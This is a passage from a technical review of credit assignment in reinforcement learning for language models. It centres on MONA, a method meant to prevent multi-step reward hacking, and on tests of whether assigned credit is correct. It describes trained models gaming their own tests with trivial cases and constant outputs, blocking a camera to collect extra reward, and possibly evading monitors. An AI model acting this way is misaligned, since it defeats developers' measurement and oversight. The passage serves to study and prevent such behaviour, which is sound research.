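The credits compare each attempt with the average of the two. Ordinary learning makes the easy tests more likely, even though the resulting program fails on almost every unsorted list. MONA makes the thorough tests more likely because the rater slightly prefers them. MONA's credit is small only because of the 0.1 weight, and normalizing the advantages separately for each step would increase it.

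### What training gives the policy a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyze the method with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. A policy has a control incentive on a variable if it could earn more by controlling that variable directly. The diagram shows this incentive as a path of arrows from the action, through the variable, to a reward that counts toward the choice of that action.

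A theorem about MONA compares the incentives behind a single action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while under MONA it has one only on the next state and on that step's reward and approval.

The proof traces the causal paths from an action to the rewards it affects. An action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to every later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts all those rewards toward the action, so the agent has an incentive to control each state along the way. MONA counts only the current step's two rewards. Later states affect only later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

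The theorem still allows the policy an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look better than it is. It also assumes that later states don't affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the task turns out before giving approval, later states do affect it, and the policy again has an incentive to control them.

The result describes the behavior that training rewards, but this doesn't fully determine what a trained policy does. A short-sighted policy can find a hack by accident if the hack's first step also looks best on its own. A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a policy that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

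### The test-writing experiment

The sorting example comes from their first experiment. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests, and a frozen copy of Gemini rated whether each was valid and correct. In the second, it wrote a program and received a reward equal to the share of those tests the program passed, minus 0.002 per character. Both methods used the same ratings and rewards, and differed only in whether the program's reward reached the test-writing step.

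The model could already solve most such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement during training, but they believe it also affected what the model explored.

Over ten runs per method, ordinary learning reached the higher measured reward, while MONA's programs did better on held-out tests of good quality. The transcripts show how the two diverged:

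- After 300 to 400 training steps, both models wrote better programs, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, its tests used only single words and an empty string, while MONA's included whole sentences.
- After about 500 steps, the ordinary model often repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a sorted list and returned the input unchanged, while the MONA model used Python's sorting function. The length penalty probably encouraged this, since leaving out the call to that function saved eight characters, or 0.016.
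- Later, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

The MONA model also tried easy tests during training, but the program's reward didn't reinforce them.

Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, questions whether MONA caused this result. If the rater scored easy and thorough tests equally, MONA would favor neither, and the result would depend on what the model already tended to write. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, agrees that the rater probably favored more thorough tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks the rater reasonably represents a person who can't judge tests well but finds ten identical ones strange.

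Both methods used the same rater, so its bias alone cannot explain the difference between them. The experiment shows that a weak preference for good first steps can be enough once later rewards no longer outweigh it. Without that preference, MONA could favor easy tests, because harder tests are more likely to contain mistakes. For example, one of the MONA model's tests expected "ThiS Is A TesT" where the correct output began "ThiS IS A TesT".

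### The camera experiment

The second experiment uses a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The intended behavior is to push one box into the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, but the agent can put both boxes in the hole if it first pushes one in front of the camera. The measured reward is 1 per box, while the true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Each move also carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

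The approval at each position equals the expected return from there under a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures for the version trained with PPO. They come from the original team's released data, so they are not an independent replication. The rewards in the table exclude the penalty for moves.

| Behavior | Measured reward | True reward | Ordinary PPO | PPO with MONA |
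|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box in the hole | 1 | 1 | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Camera blocked, both boxes in the hole | 2 | 0 | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Task not completed | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

To test whether MONA succeeded only because its policy never discovered the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as it took from scratch, so it changed what training reinforced as well as what the policy explored.

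The approval in this experiment is unusually good because it comes from the true reward. A developer who had that reward could train on it directly, so the test-writing experiment is better evidence for cases where nobody can measure what they want.

A third experiment, with loan applications, showed the same contrast. The agent trained with ordinary learning found a way to use information it was supposed to ignore, and the agent trained with MONA did not. The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected two ordinary agents to learn to coordinate their bids across rounds. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents such coordination.

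### Noisy approval and longer horizons

A developer can extend MONA beyond one step by counting the rewards of the next $M$ steps in training and using approval for everything after them. Unlike a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards gradually, this cutoff gives rewards within the horizon full weight and excludes all others from the objective. With more than one step, however, the theorem's clean separation no longer holds, because later rewards also shape the policy's later actions, which affect what an earlier step earns within its horizon.

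Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in the camera grid and added random noise to the approval. Three patterns emerged:

- Longer horizons made blocking the camera more common.
- Noisier approval made the one-step policy fail more often, but even with large noise some longer horizon gave good performance without hacking.
- With no approval at all, the policy needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Yet it hacked less than with very noisy approval, whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box.

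Moderate errors in the approval therefore don't necessarily ruin the method. But the researchers could tune the horizon this way only because they knew which behavior was a hack. In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. Since nobody knows in advance how many steps a real hack takes, Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing a conservative horizon.

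### When approval depends on what happened

In the loan experiment, hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on evidence of how the task turned out. They had a frozen model finish each task and used its final reward as the approval for the first step. The policy hacked this approval by learning to influence the frozen model's decision.

In the sorting example, suppose the approval for a set of tests is the score that a frozen programmer earns on them. If the programmer passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones, the first step earns 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 for easy ones, the same totals as under ordinary learning. The approval itself favors easy tests, so the flaw remains even though no later reward flows back from the policy's own second step.

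Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval, from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines how they would finish the task themselves and judges whether the action helps.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does. Their main experiments with language models used approval of this kind.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, which may foresee that a hack will score well without reporting that it is a hack.
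4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The overseer waits for the real outcome, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Several methods from earlier sections fall near the bottom of this list. VinePPO's rollouts, Setlur and colleagues' provers and CollabLLM's simulated conversations all score a step by playing out what follows. These methods can give more accurate credit for the measured reward, but they would also credit a step that sets up a reward hack. A model trained to predict observed returns has the same problem. It is a value model, and using its predictions as approval passes later rewards back much as PPO does with λ = 0.

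Heath tested approval from a learned overseer in the camera grid. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behavior and of hacking, and the approval was the difference between these probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent that rarely completes anything has little opportunity to hack, so this result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, which are unavailable when nobody can recognize the hack.

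### What MONA costs

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected output. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA itself could not. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect because one step gives the policy fewer ways to mislead the overseer. They call this a pragmatic argument, and their experiments don't measure how often it holds.

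Filan raises a related objection from a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves a step has to imagine where it leads, and can be wrong. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of a model's book because they imagine the finished book selling well, without realizing that it would be propaganda. The approval then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though no reward from the actual outcome has reached that step. MONA removes the incentive to exploit outcomes that the overseer doesn't foresee, but an overseer with poor judgement can still approve a harmful plan.

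Another drawback is that the agent misses good strategies that no overseer foresees. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Approval based on the experts' foresight would have discouraged it. Discouraging such a move in Go has no benefit, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is flawed, however, a surprising high-scoring strategy may be either brilliant or a reward hack.

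MONA can still produce a policy better than its overseer. If approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after each action, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. At every step it can pick the expert's action or a better one, and such improvements never lower the expected return. If approval is instead based on the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good one. Both proofs assume perfect optimization and exact value estimates, which no real overseer can provide.

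MONA's protection also depends on what counts as a step. If the model writes the tests and the program in one response, they form a single step and MONA changes nothing. The same applies to a reasoning model that plans a hack within a 20,000-token response. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Long tasks leave coding agents a lot of room for reward hacking. In *SpecBench* (2026), the worst reward-hacking gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference programs had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose reference programs had more than 25,000.

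Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because they considered the harm from reward hacking limited then, and they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They also warned that if a monitor's penalty is part of the reward, later rewards should not flow back to the monitored step, because the policy may learn to evade the monitor. By September 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) could cite several sources reporting exploits with more steps and more complex ones, so the general advice against using MONA is worth reconsidering.

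### Choosing between approval and outcomes

Hindsight simulation takes the opposite approach to MONA by using information available only after an episode ends to credit earlier steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does the same. Such methods help when foresight fails. In the television example, the shopper would approve of the false claim about 8K resolution, so MONA would reinforce it.

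Farquhar and colleagues reply that such a false claim is a single-step hack. They propose to address it by helping overseers judge better, while still keeping outcomes out of the feedback. They expect this combination to be safer for future systems that outperform people, but they don't test it against hindsight feedback.

How far to pass rewards back depends mainly on whether earlier actions can change how the outcome is measured. The chatbot cannot change a television's resolution, so learning the resolution corrects the shopper's rating. In the test-writing experiment, the policy writes the tests used to measure the outcome. If the developers had used the held-out tests for the training reward, writing easy tests would have earned nothing extra, and passing the reward back would not have encouraged it.

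A team should therefore try protecting its measure first if it can, for example with hidden tests or a grader the agent cannot edit, because this keeps the benefits of learning from outcomes. Approval with a short horizon fits better when the agent helps produce the evidence used to judge it and people can evaluate single steps reasonably well. A user's later satisfaction falls between these cases because it can expose bad advice, but training on it risks the manipulation noted in the previous section.

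## Testing whether the assigned credit is right

The earlier methods disagree about how much credit "not prime" deserves. Checking any of them requires a definition of credit that doesn't depend on the method. Zhang's survey, which covers 69 papers up to July 2026, defines credit as the difference in expected reward between the action taken and a stated alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid s, a, \rho\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid s, a', \rho\big], \qquad a' \sim q$$

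Here $s$ is the starting state, $a$ is the action taken, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a distribution $q$. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything that follows, including the policy that continues the response and the rule that scores it. Both branches must share $s$ and $\rho$.

The answer depends on the alternative and on the continuing policy. In the example about 91, the policy follows "91 is" with "not prime" half the time, and the average score is then 0.9. It must be 0.1 after "prime", because the two average 0.5. Suppose a stronger policy would average 1.0 after "not prime" and 0.5 after "prime", because it often notices the mistake. The credit for "not prime" is then:

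| Alternative | Current policy continues | Stronger policy continues |
|---|---|---|
| "prime" | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| A fresh choice by the current policy | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 1.0 − 0.75 = +0.25 |
| "composite", which means the same | 0 | 0 |

The +0.4 is the advantage from the first section, which PPO needs. The other numbers are correct values for different quantities, so a test must use the same alternative and the same continuing policy that the method assumes.

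Deleting an action to test its credit also means choosing an alternative to compare it with. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) study teams of language-model agents that pass messages to each other. They show that replacing a message with an empty one measures the value of the agent's presence instead of the value of that message compared with others the agent might have sent. This shifts all credits at that point by the same amount, and more rollouts don't remove the shift. The shift doesn't change the ranking of messages at one point, but it can make comparisons between points wrong.

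### The rollout test

The definition leads directly to a test:

1. Choose the tokens or steps before seeing any results. Include some at random, because testing only those with high credit can't reveal important steps that the method missed.
2. Restore the state just before each one.
3. Sample alternatives from the stated distribution.
4. Run several rollouts after each alternative and after the original action. The original outcome can't stand in for the original action's rollouts, because it was a single draw.
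5. Score every rollout by the same rule and subtract the averages.
6. Compare the differences with the method's credit, by sign and by rank.

The two comparisons can disagree. For the response about 91, the true advantages and the credit from GAE at λ = 0.95 were:

| Chunk | True advantage | GAE credit |
|---|---|---|
| "91 is" | 0 | 0.456 |
| "not prime" | +0.4 | 0.481 |
| "it equals" | −0.1 | 0.19 |
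| "7 × 13" | +0.2 | 0.2 |

The rank correlation between the assigned and correct credit is 0.8, where 1 means the same order. But the credit for "it equals" has the wrong sign, and "91 is" gets the second-highest credit even though it has no effect. If every phrase gets equal credit, there is no order to compare.

A method can fail this test on one response and still train the policy correctly, as equal credit does. A test for bias averages the method's credit over many responses that take the same action from the same state, and compares that average with the rollouts.

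Prefix accuracy and ProcessBench, used earlier to test reward models, are easier tests than the rollout test. VinePPO's ranking test of PPO's value network is closer to the rollout test.

### How many rollouts it takes

If each rollout succeeds or fails, the number needed in each arm (one arm for the original action and one for the alternative) is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

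where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.55 and 0.45, this gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 rollouts per arm.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed per arm, to about 1,560 for a difference of 0.05. With 16 rollouts per arm, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 0.44. When the outcome is a reward model's score, the variance of the scores replaces $p(1-p)$ in the calculation. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 rollouts per arm.

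Testing every token of a 500-token reply would take about 390,000 rollouts, and most of them would test tokens with almost no effect. If the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, the true advantages at different tokens are uncorrelated and add up to the score minus its expected value. The averages of their squares therefore add up to the variance of the score, which is at most 0.25. A token with an advantage of at least 0.1 in either direction has a squared advantage of at least 0.01, so a response can contain at most 25 such tokens on average, whether it has 500 tokens or 20,000.

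False alarms are a further problem. At the 5% level, 500 tokens with no effect would produce about 25 apparent effects.

Testing many tokens together is much more practical. One can take about 390 high-credit tokens, run one rollout per arm for each, and check whether the original tokens do better on average. This can show whether high credit tends to go to helpful tokens, though it can't verify any single one. Showing that the method distinguishes helpful tokens from unhelpful ones also requires a matching group of low-credit tokens.

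*How Much, Then Where* (2026) tests credit assignment on household tasks by replacing tokens and measuring the change in return. In actions with positive credit, replacing the tokens that received the largest shares of the credit lowered the return by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing those that received the smallest. In actions with negative credit, replacing the tokens with the largest shares raised the return by 7.9 points more. Tokens to which the model gave low probability might matter more regardless of credit, so the researchers also grouped tokens by probability alone. The differences were smaller, at 4.8 and 2.3 points.

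Using the same random numbers in both arms changes the noise but not the quantity being measured, and it can reduce the number of rollouts the test needs. If the paired outcomes then have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs half as many. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses this method for credit assignment in agents whose tools are deterministic or cached.

### When restoring the state is enough

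Zhang's survey proves that the average difference between the two arms is an unbiased estimate of the credit if the test restores everything that affects what happens next, both actions are possible in that state, and both arms use the same continuing policy, length limit and scoring rule.

Without restoration, a log of text, actions and rewards may not settle even the sign of the credit. The survey's proof uses a hidden coin flip. As an illustration, suppose an agent can search with tool A or tool B, and a status light that the log omits is on half the time. The agent uses A when the light is on and B when it is off, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds fit this log:

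| Light | Tool used | Reward | Other tool's reward, world 1 | Other tool's reward, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, A would always succeed and B would succeed half the time, so choosing A over B is worth +0.5. In world 2 it is worth −0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so they cannot be distinguished from logged data, however much there is.

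The example works because the agent's choice depended on something missing from the log. If a language model's only input is the recorded text, its random sampling can't depend on the hidden light, and comparing average rewards after A and after B would give the right answer. It is therefore important to record every input to the policy, including images and retrieved memories. The comparison also requires the same text to recur many times, which is rare in long tasks.

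Chen and colleagues require a rollout test to restore the whole environment, except that random components, such as a tool with variable results, can be resampled from the same distribution. Resampling adds noise but no bias.

### Noise from feeding the text back in

For plain text, feeding the earlier tokens back into the model restores its state only approximately. The internal numbers differ slightly from those in the original run because rounding depends on how the software groups its calculations. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on school math problems, at tokens where the model's top two choices were close. Each credit estimate used between 1 and 16 rollouts per arm.

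Matteson first repeated the same measurement from the saved internal state, with the same random seeds. Between 9% and 23% of the estimates changed sign or moved to or from zero. When Matteson fed the text back in instead of using the saved state, 34% to 49% changed in one of these ways. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and only 0.5% to 6.2% were sign reversals. Software that keeps the rounding independent of the grouping removed every difference.

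The errors were close to zero on average, so re-feeding should matter little in a test that averages hundreds of rollouts. It matters more when researchers use a few rollouts to pick out "critical" tokens. The tokens chosen with and without re-feeding overlapped by 34% to 90%, while those chosen in two runs from the saved state overlapped by 63% to 96%.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a test that takes especially little compute. They replace a token with the model's second choice, let the model finish by always taking its most likely token, and call the original token causal if the answer changes from right to wrong. Individual labels are unreliable because each comes from a single rollout, and the labels describe a policy that never samples.

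### Checking the reference first

Rollout estimates are noisy, so a method's credits can disagree with them even if the credits are right. Measuring the same credits twice with independent rollouts shows how much agreement to expect.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026; not the survey's author) did this for 172 turns in ALFWorld, the household tasks from the section on later turns. It measured each turn's credit twice, each time using 16 rollouts for the original action and 16 for each of four alternatives, for a total of 27,520 rollouts. The ordinary correlation between the two measurements was 0.74, but the rank correlation was only 0.33. A few turns with large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the order of the rest is mostly noise. Only 3 of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero.

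Agreement was better within single attempts, where the median rank correlation was 0.60, but the correlation was undefined for a third of attempts because of ties. Scores from a language-model judge had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with an earlier reference that used three rollouts per action. Scores from a hindsight-based method had a correlation of 0.02, which was indistinguishable from chance. Because that reference was so noisy, the low correlations do not prove that the scores are bad.

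Chen and colleagues studied a clearer case, in which two agents worked as a team to solve math problems. When each message was measured twice with 16 rollouts, the two sets of measurements had a rank correlation of 0.73. Measurements with four rollouts had a correlation of 0.69 with the 16-rollout reference, while a value model trained on the same kind of rollouts had a correlation of only 0.29. Noise in the reference is therefore far too small to explain how poorly the value model ranked the messages.

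Their results also show when such a test can't work. The expected agreement between two measurements is roughly

$$\frac{S}{S + N}$$

where $S$ is the variance of the true values among the alternatives and $N$ is the noise variance of one measurement. For the first message in the two-agent team, $S$ was 0.077 and $N$ was 0.046 with two rollouts per message, which predicts 0.63. They observed 0.64. In a chain of ten agents, $S$ was only 0.003 and the observed agreement was 0.01. The first agent's choice of message hardly affected the result, so there was almost nothing to rank.

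The comparison must also match the claim, so a test of whether credit scores find the right turn needs randomly chosen turns as a baseline. Haiyue Zhang used credit scores to choose where to change course in 30 failed attempts. Rollouts that took a better action at the chosen turn succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than rollouts that repeated the original action. But choosing turns by score beat choosing them at random by only 3.3 points, with an uncertainty range from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the gain may have come from finding a better action rather than the right turn.

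### What published studies report

The survey checked what 42 of its papers report about their experiments:

| Question | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Compared with a method that gives a whole response or attempt one credit? | 40 |
| Tested the credit component separately? | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods? | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| Measured the added computation? | 21 directly, 2 indirectly |
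| Repeated the training? | 10 |
| Reported no uncertainty at all? | 21 |

Almost all the papers include a suitable baseline, but fewer than half fully match its budget. Extra rollouts or a second model can improve training even if the credit assignment is no better, so the cause of a gain is unclear when the budgets differ.

Repeated training is rarer still, and only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning reports it. Seven others repeated only the evaluation, which measures how much one trained model's score varies but not how much training runs differ. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and the counts describe what the papers report, not whether their methods work. Still, the many gains of two or three points from single runs in earlier sections are weak evidence.

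### Credit for the score or for what people want

If the learned reward model scores the rollouts, the rollout test only checks whether credit is right for the reward model's score, which may differ from what people want. A method that credits flattering openings because the reward model scores them too highly, as in the earlier VinePPO example, can therefore pass the test, and running more rollouts won't expose the error.

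A second test should therefore use human judgements. People can compare finished rollouts from the two arms without knowing which is which, and the arm with higher credit should win more often. If its true win rate is 60%, about 195 comparisons are enough to distinguish this from an even split, with the same error rates as before. A true rate of 55% requires about 780. The pairs can come from many positions, as in the pooled test above.

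The two tests help show whether the fault is in the credit method or the reward model. If the credit doesn't match the reward model's own scores, the credit method needs work. If it matches the scores but people prefer the other arm, the reward model needs work.

The human comparisons must not come from the reward model's training data. The responses should come from the current policy, because a reward model that is accurate on old responses can be wrong on new ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. When readers can't judge a response right away, as with the television advice, they should rate it once the outcome is known.

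A stronger, separate reward model is a cheaper substitute for human judges. Every 50 training steps, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures how often the training reward model and a separate one agree on which of two responses from the current policy is better. A fall in agreement is a useful warning, but some human comparisons are still necessary because both models can make the same mistake. The independent language models that judged SCAR's outputs could also share mistakes with the reward model used in training.

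Several ratings of the same response help to estimate in advance how much people will gain from a higher score. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human-rated quality as

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

where $d$ is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, $A$ measures how closely the score follows human ratings, and $B$ measures how the benefit changes as high-scoring responses become more common. With $A = 1$ and $B = -1.5$, the predicted gain at $d = 0.1$ is 0.17, compared with 0.32 if one ignored $B$. The formula predicted ratings of held-out items better than $A$ alone, but the researchers tested it only up to $d = 0.1$. In a small experiment with actual DPO training, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would give.

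### Why a faster rise in reward proves little

Many of the earlier results show that a new way of dividing credit raised the reward faster, but they don't show that responses improved. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the training score kept rising while a stronger reward model's score peaked and then fell. If the training score is flawed, assigning credit for it more accurately could make a policy reach that decline sooner.

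Even a real improvement doesn't prove that the credit went to the right places. Changing the credit also changes the size of the updates and how many tokens they affect. A control run should therefore keep the same credit values but assign them to random positions.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) ran this control on a retail customer service agent. Every version was trained on the same attempts for one update, and all updates were limited to the same size. On held-out tasks, the untrained model scored 0.522, and the model trained with equal credit for every turn scored 0.563. Concentrating the credit on turns that made visible progress gave 0.510, and concentrating it on random turns gave 0.513. In 98% of attempts, the only visible progress was the final change to the database, although success required five to eight tool calls. Concentrated credit therefore missed most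 of the necessary calls, whether the chosen turns showed progress or were random.

Li and colleagues' method for math, which weights tokens by how strongly they affect the model's final answer, passed a similar check. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 53.7 over several benchmarks, compared with 51.3 for GRPO and 51.1 with random token weights, so uneven credit alone did not produce the gain.
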